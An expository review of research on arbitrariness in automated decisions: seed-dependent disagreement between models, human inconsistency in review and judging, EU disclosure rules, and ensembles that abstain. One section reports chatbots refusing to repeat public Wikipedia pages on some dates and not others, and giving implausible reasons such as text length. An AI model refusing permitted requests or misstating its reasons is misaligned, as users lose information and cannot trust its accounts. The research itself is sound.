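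Majumdar and colleagues attribute the models' disagreements mainly to different readings of the policy. In one common conflict, Gemma labeled a post rude and more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe and more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these conflicts and agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time.

If this explanation is right, the disagreements are more like those between two competent judges than like coin flips. Gomez and colleagues accept that conflicting decisions would not violate free expression if clear and explainable differences in reasoning accounted for them. The evidence for such differences is suggestive but incomplete. A model may cite rules only because they fit an answer it has already reached. The researchers also set the temperature to zero and didn't test whether repeated runs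 of the same model would differ. Even if each reading of the policy is reasonable, the decision on a borderline post still depends on which model the platform happens to use.

### When every run makes the same mistake

Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate because the same word can express affection or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, usually aimed at women, gay men and Black people. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

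Agreement between the systems and the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is what chance would produce. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses of slurs, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and an OpenAI moderation system beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The WildGuard system flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts. Nearly every system did worst on the slur against Black people.

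Random variation in the output explains little of this failure, because three of the systems gave essentially identical explanations on each of three runs. Such consistent mistakes are probably worse than random ones for someone whose community uses a reclaimed word every day, because posting again won't help.

Chance and Chang conclude, however, that what happens to a reclaimed post depends less on any stated policy than on whose software the platform uses. A platform may have good reasons for its choice, such as price or overall accuracy, but few of them concern reclaimed speech. For the person who wrote the post, this is much like depending on a random seed that no one examined.

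The results probably overstate the problem for today's best moderators, since the systems included older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The annotators also had an advantage, because the researchers who built the collection had asked them to suppose that the author belonged to the community, which a platform often can't know. Telling a model to be more lenient isn't a full solution. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a Google system, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became less likely to flag derogatory uses, which would have left the targets of real abuse less protected.

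### Refusals that come and go

Expressive rights include the right to seek and receive information, which chatbots can affect by refusing requests. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such refusals over several months in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. About every two weeks, they gave language models the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political subjects and asked them to repeat it.

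In the latest results, GPT-5 refused only 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 only 3.9%. But GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages (5.55%) on some dates and accepted them on others, and GPT-5 did the same with 62 pages (1.99%). The Chinese model DeepSeek was the most consistent of these models, with results that changed between dates for at most 0.22% of pages. It was also by far the most restrictive on subjects that are sensitive in China, where it refused about 31% of pages.

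The models' stated reasons for refusing were not always believable. In about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the length of the text. In one case, this was the reason given for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although the researchers counted more than 380 instances in which the model had repeated a longer page. A user given this explanation would not learn whether the subject contributed to the refusal. The harm to that user is small, since anyone can read Wikipedia directly, but the same behaviour could matter more when people rely on a chatbot to find or summarise information.

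A refusal that appears on one date may reflect a new company policy, a change to the model or chance. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, refusals of pages about abortion rose for both GPT models. To investigate the abortion refusals, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 some of the requests another 100 times each. It refused the page on the history of abortion every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 of 100 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular checks.

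The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they could not establish why. Their repeated runs also show how easily a single check can mislead. If a model has a constant 75% chance of refusing a page, two checks will give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though neither the model nor the company's policy has changed.

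## Are human deciders less arbitrary, and do they correct the machine?

An author whose post is removed because of a random seed might have done no better with a human moderator. People often decide the same case differently, so a fair assessment compares an automated system with the people it replaces or advises.

### Two committees for one paper

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, ran an experiment that resembles training a model twice. They picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

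Because two committees judged the same papers, the experiment captures every source of disagreement between them, though it can't show which committee was right. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They actually disagreed on 23%, so reading the papers removed only about a third of the disagreement that random decisions would have produced.

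The Catalan risk models did much better on this measure. The error rates of the initial scoring systems imply that they labelled roughly half of the released people as likely to reoffend, so random labels would have conflicted about 50% of the time. The models conflicted 9% of the time, about four-fifths less. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and all the Catalan models learned from the same records.

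Many of the disputed papers were close calls. The disagreement falls to 16.0% if we count decisions that a committee had marked as open to change as agreeing with the neighbouring outcome. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions, so one panel's unanimity doesn't guarantee that another panel would agree. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because authors sometimes replied more fully to reviewers who had given them better scores.

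A more selective conference would have been more arbitrary. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for special presentations, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with just three in common.

### Where human inconsistency comes from

In *Noise*, a summary of their book with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three sources of unwanted variation in human judgment. Some people are generally harsher than others (level noise). The same person may decide differently when tired or in a bad mood (occasion noise). People also differ in which cases they treat harshly, so an otherwise lenient judge may be severe with repeat offenders (pattern noise). Sibony and Sunstein consider pattern noise the largest source in many settings.

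The NeurIPS data fit that view. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an earlier version of the experiment, which they had run in 2014 and in which the committees split on 43 of 166 papers. They modelled each reviewer's score as

score = quality all reviewers recognise + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General leniency explained little of the variation in scores, and a reviewer's own opinion of a paper explained about as much as the quality that reviewers agreed on. The estimate for opinion may include some occasion noise, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

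Professional judgments outside science vary a good deal too. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. At an insurance company, underwriters' prices varied five times as much as executives expected. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer who accidentally sent one application to two offices of a financial firm and received very different quotes.

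Sibony and Sunstein call noise a form of error. That description fits insurance, where a badly set price loses either customers or money. A prison sentence, however, may have no single correct length. If two judges then give different sentences in the same case, the difference is arbitrary even if nobody can show that either judge made a mistake.

### Asylum by assignment

American asylum cases show how large level noise can be. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied immigration courts that assign cases to even out the workload, regardless of merit. Judges in the same courthouse should therefore receive similar mixes of strong and weak claims. Yet one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In New York, judges' grant rates for applicants from 15 countries ranged from 6% to 91%.

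No two judges decided the same case, so the study can't count conflicting decisions, but the judges' grant rates give a minimum for how often they would conflict. If two judges with equivalent caseloads grant shares a and b of their cases, they would decide at least a share |a − b| of the same cases differently. For the two Miami judges, that minimum is 83%. They are the extreme pair, but a third of the judges in that court had grant rates more than 50% above or below its average.

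The difference between judges' grant rates gives only a minimum estimate of how often they disagree, and that estimate can be far too low. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree about every applicant or about none, and their grant rates would be the same either way. Comparing grant rates therefore reveals level noise but misses pattern noise.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, looked for patterns specific to individual judges in 18,937 French child custody rulings. Models trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a model trained on many judges, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The individual patterns also didn't carry over to other judges. This suggests that the judge's identity matters, but cases weren't randomly assigned for the study, so the judges may have seen different kinds of families.

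None of these studies can identify the better judge. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the one deciding fairly. The inconsistency is also hard to remove. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, an analysis of immigration records, differences between judges shrank somewhat after the courts improved training and supervision, but had grown markedly again by 2016.

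### One model in place of many people

This inconsistency among people seems to favor replacing them with one model. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment and reduces errors. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, disputes that algorithms eliminate noise, because inputs can contain measurement errors and some systems give different outputs on different runs. Priest's experiment with reworded complaints supports Mills on this point.

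Another objection applies even to a perfectly consistent model. Suppose the Miami court drew one of its judges by lot and made the others follow that judge's standards. Applicants with the same claim would now win or lose together, but before the draw, each applicant's chance of asylum would be the same as when the court assigned judges case by case. The court would have replaced many lotteries with one. Deploying one of several equally accurate models does much the same thing.

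The objection is weaker if the model learned from all the judges. Such a model reflects their average more than one judge's habits, and Sibony and Sunstein recommend averaging judgments to reduce noise among people. Two models trained this way might still disagree about close cases, but probably much less often than the most and least generous judges in Miami. Replacing very inconsistent officials with one model can therefore reduce the number of outcomes that depend on chance, though not to zero.

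People lose the benefit of a second opinion when deciders share a model. Asylum officers refer about 65% of applicants to an immigration judge, who hears the claim afresh, and a scientist whose paper NeurIPS rejects can send it to another conference. These second chances help only if the next decider might see the case differently, which is why a shared model can lead to systemic exclusion. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that peer-review committees that chose papers by counting their references would be perfectly consistent and often wrong, and that variation could keep committees from always rejecting a particular type of paper.

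### Two scores for one applicant

Many organisations keep their staff and give them a model's score as advice. Advice from a single model can make people more consistent. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. The final estimates of people who saw a machine's estimate were more accurate, and closer to one another, than those of people who only reviewed their own answers. If they converged because they moved towards the machine's figure, a different model would presumably have moved them towards a different figure.

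*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested whether this happens in real decisions. The researchers define algorithmic sensitivity as the effect of showing the decider the more favourable of two scores for the same person:

P(admitted if the higher score is shown) − P(admitted if the lower score is shown).

The researchers measured it during the 2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and wanted another signal to help its officers decide where to focus. The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, according to the decile their prediction fell in.

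The models were similarly accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model, without knowing which model it was. This design avoids deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model, and it separates the effect of the displayed score from the applicant's merits.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, about 4.0% got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. If the displayed score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 21% of the time (p = 0.21).

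### What the null result leaves open

The 95% confidence interval for the effect is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. An increase of 1.1 points is large when only 4% of applicants get in, although the researchers say the interval rules out substantial sensitivity. An increase of that size would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about 27%, and about 150 more applicants would get in if officers saw the higher score instead of the lower one for all 14,305. At the bottom of the interval, seeing the higher score would slightly reduce an applicant's chances.

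The researchers also checked whether the effect grew with the gap between the two scores, and found no consistent pattern. However, when the first model gave the higher score, the effects they report for individual gap sizes have the opposite sign to the one their admission rates imply. For the roughly 4,000 applicants whose scores differed by three to six points, the reported rates combine to an admission rate of about 2.5% with the lower score and 3.4% with the higher. For smaller gaps, the difference was only about 0.15 percentage points. The larger difference has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so it may well be due to chance, especially since this grouping was not planned in advance. But it is a reason not to treat the experiment as proof that officers disregard large differences in scores.

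Even if the true effect is zero, the experiment doesn't show whether officers paid little attention to the scores or used them while discounting modest differences. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores mattered. But both models were trained to predict admission, so their scores would correlate with the decisions even if no officer looked at them.

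The result also doesn't show that the admissions decisions were free of chance. If officers ignored the scores, the choice of model made no difference, but an applicant's outcome could still have depended on which officer read the file. The experiment didn't measure that. Nor did it isolate the effect of the random seed, because the two models learned from different years of applications and some of their disagreement may reflect real changes between those years.

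### Where scores do change decisions

The university gave officers the score as a rough guide, with no cutoff or recommendation. In Virginia, by contrast, courts built a risk score into their sentencing guidelines, which recommended alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with similar offenders just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. An equally accurate tool that put some of these people on the other side of the cutoff would probably have changed some of their sentences.

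Judges still followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid incarceration, and over time they seemed to use the scores less. They were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. If judges had followed the tool fully, the incarceration rate for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for older ones, but it rose by only four. The tool left out the idea that young people are less blameworthy, and judges were correcting for that. They would have had the same reason to depart from any other accurate risk score, so their leniency doesn't show that they could detect the role of chance in this one.

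A recommendation can influence judges even when it gives them no new information. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail could already see whether a tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional US central bank, explains that a score of 13 points counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

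Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a tool to see that these people were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the recommendation shifts part of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it.

Other evidence from bail courts fits this explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. A defendant's freedom could therefore depend on the election date as well as the score. The American Constitution Society (2018) also reports that judges in Kentucky and Virginia vary enormously in how closely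 they follow risk assessments.

Scores don't always have such effects in court. The admissions paper describes a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall impact on their decisions. These court studies show that judges respond to scores and recommendations, but none compared two equally accurate tools, so they don't directly measure how much of a model's arbitrariness reaches the defendant.

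### Why chance is harder to catch than error

People who supervise software may defer to it even when they have the information to spot its mistakes, which is called automation bias. The admissions paper cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. But in a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, child welfare workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed risk score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

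Overriding a model isn't always an improvement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Arbitrariness is harder for a reviewer to notice than error. A child welfare worker who knows a family's history can see that a score doesn't fit it. But if two equally accurate models give an applicant a 4 and a 7, both scores may be plausible readings of the same file, so reviewers who are good at catching mistakes may still accept a score that depends on chance.

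### When human review can absorb chance

Human review is most likely to limit the effects of chance when reviewers form their own view from the evidence and give the score little weight. The admissions officers were experienced, could read recommendation letters that the models lacked, and had no cutoff to apply. The researchers think these conditions may explain their result, but didn't test this by varying them. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day, or who will be blamed only for departing from them, is much more likely to pass on the model's arbitrariness. Rules that require only that a human be involved don't distinguish between these two kinds of review.

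Reviewers can also add more chance than they remove. Suppose two equally accurate models would disagree about 10% of cases, and two reviewers working without a score would disagree about 20%. If reviewers follow the score in 80% of cases and ignore it in the rest, repeating the process with a different model and reviewer would change 8% of outcomes because of the model and 4% because of the reviewer. That total of 12% is more than the 10% that would change without reviewers. If reviewers always ignored the score, 20% of outcomes would depend on who reviewed the case and none on the model.

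An organisation can avoid this by sending reviewers only the cases on which its models split evenly. Two reviewers picked at random from a large staff can't be expected to disagree about such cases more often than the models do, and they may do better if they have evidence that the models lacked. The organisation should also tell reviewers that the models disagreed, because a single score would make an evenly split case look settled.

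## Which reporting rules and remedies catch what accuracy misses?

A reviewer can learn that models disagreed about a case only if somebody has compared them. European Union law already requires companies to disclose much about their automated decisions, but most of these disclosures concern error.

### What platforms have to publish

Article 15 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms and other internet services to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report has to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Most small companies are exempt.

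The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy but doesn't define it. If one post in 100 breaks the rules, a program that never removes anything is 99% accurate, so a platform could comply by publishing a nearly meaningless number. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, 2023) interprets the duty as requiring platforms to report precision and recall. Platforms could still calculate recall in several ways that fit the Act's wording, and Wei calls for legal clarification.

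Better figures of this kind still wouldn't show how much the decisions depend on chance. The classifier that removed 190 of 1,000 posts, 30 of them wrongly, also missed 40 toxic ones, so its accuracy is 93%, its precision 84% and its recall 80%. A version trained from a different random seed could match all three figures while making its 70 mistakes on 70 other posts. The platform would publish the same report whichever version it used, although the two would classify 140 posts differently. To show this, the platform would have to train a second version and publish the share of posts the two classify differently. The Act lets the European Commission set templates for the reports, and the Commission could include that figure in them.

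Article 17 entitles users to a statement of reasons when a platform removes or restricts their posts. The statement must set out the facts the platform relied on, the law or platform rule it applied, and whether it used automated tools. This helps users contest errors. For example, a user who reads that her post broke the rule on insults can reply that she quoted the insult to criticise it. But the statement can be true even if another random seed would have kept the post, and Article 17 doesn't require the platform to tell her that.

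Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". The Act doesn't define "arbitrary", and this duty covers the handling of the complaint, not the original removal. For the removal, Article 14 requires platforms to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their terms. A lawyer could argue that a removal isn't objective if it depends on a seed nobody examined. The platform would answer that its model applies the same criteria to every post.

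Another rule in Article 20 offers more practical protection. Platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions, so rerunning the same model is not enough. If a person reads the post and applies the rule to it, the outcome no longer depends on the random seed, even if nobody discovers that it once did. Article 20 protects only people who complain, and they have at least six months to do so. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain.

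Platforms also have to publish how many decisions they reversed after complaints. A high number indicates a problem but doesn't identify the cause. A platform could look for the cause by running the reversed cases through a few other versions of its model. If every version would have removed a post that staff later restored, the error is consistent, and retraining with another seed won't fix it. If the versions disagree, the post was probably removed by chance.

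### Does the AI Act require a figure for each person?

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires more detailed information for uses it classes as high-risk, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits but not content moderation. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that this information should include how far equally accurate models disagree about each person.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission has told the bodies that write technical standards for the Act that accuracy here means a system's capability to perform its task. It warned them not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy", such as the share of correct answers. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to document the system's accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires the provider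 to give similar information, "when appropriate", to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Suppose half of a set of equally accurate models would reject a job applicant and half would accept her. Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that none of these models can judge her reliably, whatever their overall accuracy. The conflict ratio (the share of models on the minority side) would then describe how well the system performs for her specifically.

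A provider can't calculate this ratio in advance for people who haven't applied yet. The researchers therefore suggest that the provider give the deployer a tool to calculate it for each new applicant, for example one that stores a few alternative models. The deployer should then involve a person in the contested cases. The researchers acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers.

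The Act's wording supports their argument less than their quotations suggest. Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain, refers to accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", and their quotation leaves out the last four words. Because of the "or", a provider that reports accuracy separately for women and men, or for younger and older applicants, seems to comply. The timing also favours this reading, because providers write the documentation before the system assesses any applicants, when they can measure accuracy for groups but not for named individuals. The same annex uses "persons or groups of persons" in its passage on design choices, which suggests that this is a stock phrase for the people a system is meant for.

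Frohnapfel and colleagues could reply that if "specific persons" only meant groups, the drafters had no need to mention groups as well. That is a fair point about drafting, but the text joins the two with "or", so it doesn't require both.

A conflict ratio is calculated without the correct answers, so it may not count as a measure of accuracy, but it does give a minimum for the share of models that are wrong. If a share c of the models is on the minority side and the case has a correct answer, the share that gets it wrong is either c or 1 − c, so at least c. A conflict ratio of 0.4 therefore means that at least 40% of the equally accurate models misjudge this person, which a deployer would surely want to know. A ratio of zero is much less informative, because all the models may make the same mistake, as every version of the care assessment software would have done with the amputee.

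So the Act allows providers to report conflict ratios but does not clearly require them to. Another part of Annex IV may be more useful against arbitrariness, because it requires providers to document their key design choices and the rationale for them. If a regulator regarded the choice of training run as a key design choice, a provider that compared 20 runs could explain why it picked one, while a provider that trained a single model would have no rationale to document. However, the documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify systems, so a rejected applicant would not normally see it.

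None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. The amendment still requires the documentation to contain at least what Annex IV lists, though smaller companies may provide it in a simplified form.

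The delay leaves time to settle the matter in technical standards. Under the Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply. The standards bodies had not finished their work when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, and it was unclear whether the standards would cover individual performance. A standard that called for conflict ratios would help applicants more than any argument about the word "or".

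### A right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had relied on the company's automated assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month.

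The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that sending a complex formula would not be enough. A company might meet the duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If it objects that the information is a trade secret, it has to disclose it to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

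An explanation like this helps customers find errors of fact. A customer who learns that the assessment relied on an unpaid bill can show that she paid it. The explanation is much less useful for finding out whether chance affected the result, because it describes only the model in use. The company might tell her that she would have got the contract with €200 more in monthly income, which can be true even if another equally accurate model would have approved her with the income she has. An account of how different personal data would have changed the result also leaves out the random seed, which isn't personal data. A lawyer could argue that choosing among equally good models is part of the procedure, but the Court did not have to consider this.

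The explanation can also depend on the seed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained neural networks on German Credit, a small set of loan records, with a different seed for each network. They calculated which features had most influenced each prediction. For the same applicant, the top-five lists from two networks shared just over one feature on average. The lists for two different applicants from a single network overlapped almost as much. Some features counted in an applicant's favour in one network and against her in another.

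German Credit is an extreme case. On census income data, two networks typically shared about four of the top five features. But Black and colleagues also prove that two networks can make the same prediction for everyone while the quantities behind this kind of explanation differ almost everywhere. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person and give different explanations, each faithful to the lender's own model.

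Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes a little further than the privacy law because it also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. The 2026 amendment didn't change it, but the rules that class a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so few people are likely to use the right before then.

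### Six models against four

Developers can also change how the system reaches its decisions. Suppose a lender trains ten equally accurate models that differ only in their random seeds. Six would refuse a particular applicant and four would approve her.

The easiest response is to fix the random seed and record it. An auditor with the same data, code and hardware then has a good chance of recreating the model, and the applicant gets the same answer every time she asks. But the decision is still arbitrary, because a lender that fixed the seed at 3 might refuse her while one that fixed it at 7 approved her, and neither could justify its choice.

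The lender could instead let all ten models vote. When each model learns from its own random resample of the data, this is bagging, a method Breiman introduced. It often improves accuracy, because mistakes that only a few models make get outvoted. In this case the models vote six to four against the loan, so the lender refuses it.

With only ten models, that result is fragile. Suppose that 60% of all the models the lender could have trained would refuse her. If it trained ten new ones, there would be a 63% chance that most would refuse her, a 17% chance that most would approve her and a 20% chance of a tie. With 1,000 models, the majority would almost never change, and the lender could truthfully say that the seed had not decided her case.

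If a lender decides by majority vote among models, an applicant rejected by 60% of them would receive the same bare refusal as somebody rejected by all of them. Cooper and colleagues object that a majority vote treats a model that does slightly better than chance as good enough, so voting alone cannot remove arbitrariness for people on whom the models split evenly. A steady 60% majority is only weak evidence that the applicant is a poor risk, particularly if all the models learned from the same records. If the lender told her and its own staff about the split, they would at least know how doubtful the refusal was.

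Voting also makes decisions harder to explain. Singh and Castillo give this as a reason to avoid combining models in decisions about prisoners, where a judge or inmate may need to see how each fact affected the score. The lender would also have to run every model for every applicant.

### Systems that decline to decide

Black and colleagues add an option to abstain. Their selective ensemble works as follows:

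1. Train n models, drawing a new seed for each.
2. For each case, count the votes for the two most popular answers.
3. Calculate how often a fair coin, tossed as many times as there were votes for those two answers, would produce a split at least that uneven.
4. If this would happen no more than 5% of the time, give the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain.

A fair coin tossed ten times gives a split of six to four or wider about 75% of the time, so the ensemble would abstain on the loan applicant. An ensemble of ten models decides only when at least nine agree. Five models can never meet the standard, because five tosses of a fair coin all match 6.25% of the time.

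The researchers tested this on seven datasets, mostly about finance and medicine. They first drew 24 single models for each of the five tabular datasets and fewer for the two image datasets. When only the random seed varied, at least two single models disagreed on 57% of the cases in German Credit and on between 4% and 10% in the other datasets. Leaving out one training record also produced disagreement on 26% of the German Credit cases. The selective ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted one another on any dataset.

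The drawback was that the ensembles left some cases undecided. With 20 models trained from different seeds, they abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six of the datasets and on 16.5% in German Credit. With five models, they necessarily abstained on every case.

The German Credit results also show that an ordinary majority vote would have done little for the undecided applicants. A majority vote among 20 models was right in about 74.7% of cases, while the selective ensemble was right in 66.4%. Since the ensemble follows the majority whenever it decides, the missing 8.3 points must come from the 16.5% of cases it declined. The majority was therefore right in roughly half of those cases, about as often as random guessing would be.

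Cooper and colleagues instead calculate each case's self-consistency and give the majority's answer only if that score reaches a chosen level. In their example the level is 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree. The loan applicant's self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 6 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 0.47, so this system would abstain as well.

The two methods part company when a 60–40 split persists in a larger set of models:

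| Method | 6 of 10 models refuse | 600 of 1,000 models refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed seed** | Whatever the chosen model says | Whatever the chosen model says |
| **Majority vote** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Selective ensemble, 5% test** | Abstain | Refuse |
| **Self-consistency of at least 0.75** | Abstain | Abstain |

The coin test establishes which answer most models give. Once 1,000 models have voted, there is no serious doubt that most would refuse, so the selective ensemble refuses. That removes the influence of the seed, but 40% of the models still disagree. The self-consistency threshold is for people who find that much disagreement unacceptable, however firmly it is established. Cooper and colleagues say that the method of Black and colleagues does not address the arbitrariness they mean, and the last column shows why.

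Their stricter test leaves many cases undecided. On COMPAS, random forests would fall short of 0.75 for almost half of the people. On the Old Adult income data, the system was wrong about 8% of the people it decided, compared with 17% for single models, and the error rate among those it declined to decide was close to 40%. It also declined to decide for more men than women. Cooper and colleagues think that may be better than making more inaccurate and arbitrary predictions about one group, provided that the people left undecided get a decision another way.

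To reduce the number of undecided cases, the researchers also tried a version in which each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote among many models. The system then abstained less often, and its error rate on Old Adult rose to 14%. But this version can hide disagreement among the models. Suppose each voter combines 101 models, and 60% of all models would refuse the loan applicant. If the models behave roughly like independent samples, about 98% of the voters would refuse her. Self-consistency would rise to about 0.96, and the system would refuse her even though 40% of the models would not. A developer who reports self-consistency therefore has to say whether it describes single models or votes.

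Training many models takes little computing when the data are tables of loan or court records. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours of computing time, far more than the few hundred that a developer usually needs. But Ganesh and colleagues warn in their survey that training many large models is expensive. An organisation that uses somebody else's language model can't retrain it. It can measure how much the answer changes when it repeats the request or rewords the prompt, but not how much the answer depends on training.

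An ensemble can reveal only the effects of the random factors that its developer varied. Neither voting nor abstaining catches a mistake that every model shares. If all the lender's models count a postcode against applicants, a reliable borrower who lives there will get a unanimous refusal.

### Who decides the cases that software declines?

Abstaining only postpones the decision. Black and colleagues leave it to each organisation to say what an abstention means, which matters a good deal to the person concerned. Someone whose post stays up until it is checked loses nothing, while a benefit claimant may go without money until an official reaches her file. The organisation can also settle such cases with a rule that counts doubt in the person's favour, such as Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule for inmates.

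Sending cases on which models disagree to human reviewers is meant to reduce arbitrariness, because the outcome then depends on a person's judgment of the file rather than the choice of model, although reviewers can be inconsistent too. It also catches some errors, but not those that all the models make, because those cases are never sent for review.

The moderators' workload depends on where the organisation sets the threshold. In the experiment by Gomez and colleagues, the typical contested post split the detectors about 30 to 5, which gives a self-consistency of 0.748. That is just below 0.75, so a large platform that adopted 0.75 as its threshold might have to send many posts to moderators. It could reasonably send them only the posts that split the detectors almost evenly and let the majority of detectors decide the rest.

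A duty to give reasons addresses a different fault, the lack of any stated basis for the decision. Reasons let the person correct false facts and object to a bad rule, so they can expose consistent errors that comparing models would miss. If all of the lender's models refuse an applicant because of her postcode, the refusal is much harder to defend once the lender has to state that reason. But reasons rarely show whether chance decided the outcome, because a competent writer can usually defend either side of a close case. If the lender also had to disclose in its letter that four of its ten models would have approved the loan, an applicant in a close case would know that it was close and that an appeal might succeed.

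An appeal to an independent decider protects against bias and against the organisation's reluctance to admit a mistake, and it can correct errors that every model shares. Whether it also corrects arbitrariness depends on how the appeal body reviews the case. If the body asks only whether the refusal was reasonable, it will uphold most refusals where good models disagree, because either answer was reasonable, so an applicant refused by chance will usually lose again. If it decides the case afresh, the outcome no longer depends on the first model's random seed.

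Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, European users can take a moderation dispute to a certified organisation, independent of the platform, that tries to settle it out of court. The organisation's decisions don't bind the platform.

A person who has lost by chance has little reason to suspect it and file an appeal, because the decision looks like any other. Contested-case review finds her case without her having to file anything. An appeal could, however, help the amputee whom the care software misjudged. Every version of the software would have agreed about him, so comparing versions would never have flagged his case, but he knew the assessment was wrong and needed only someone with the authority to listen.
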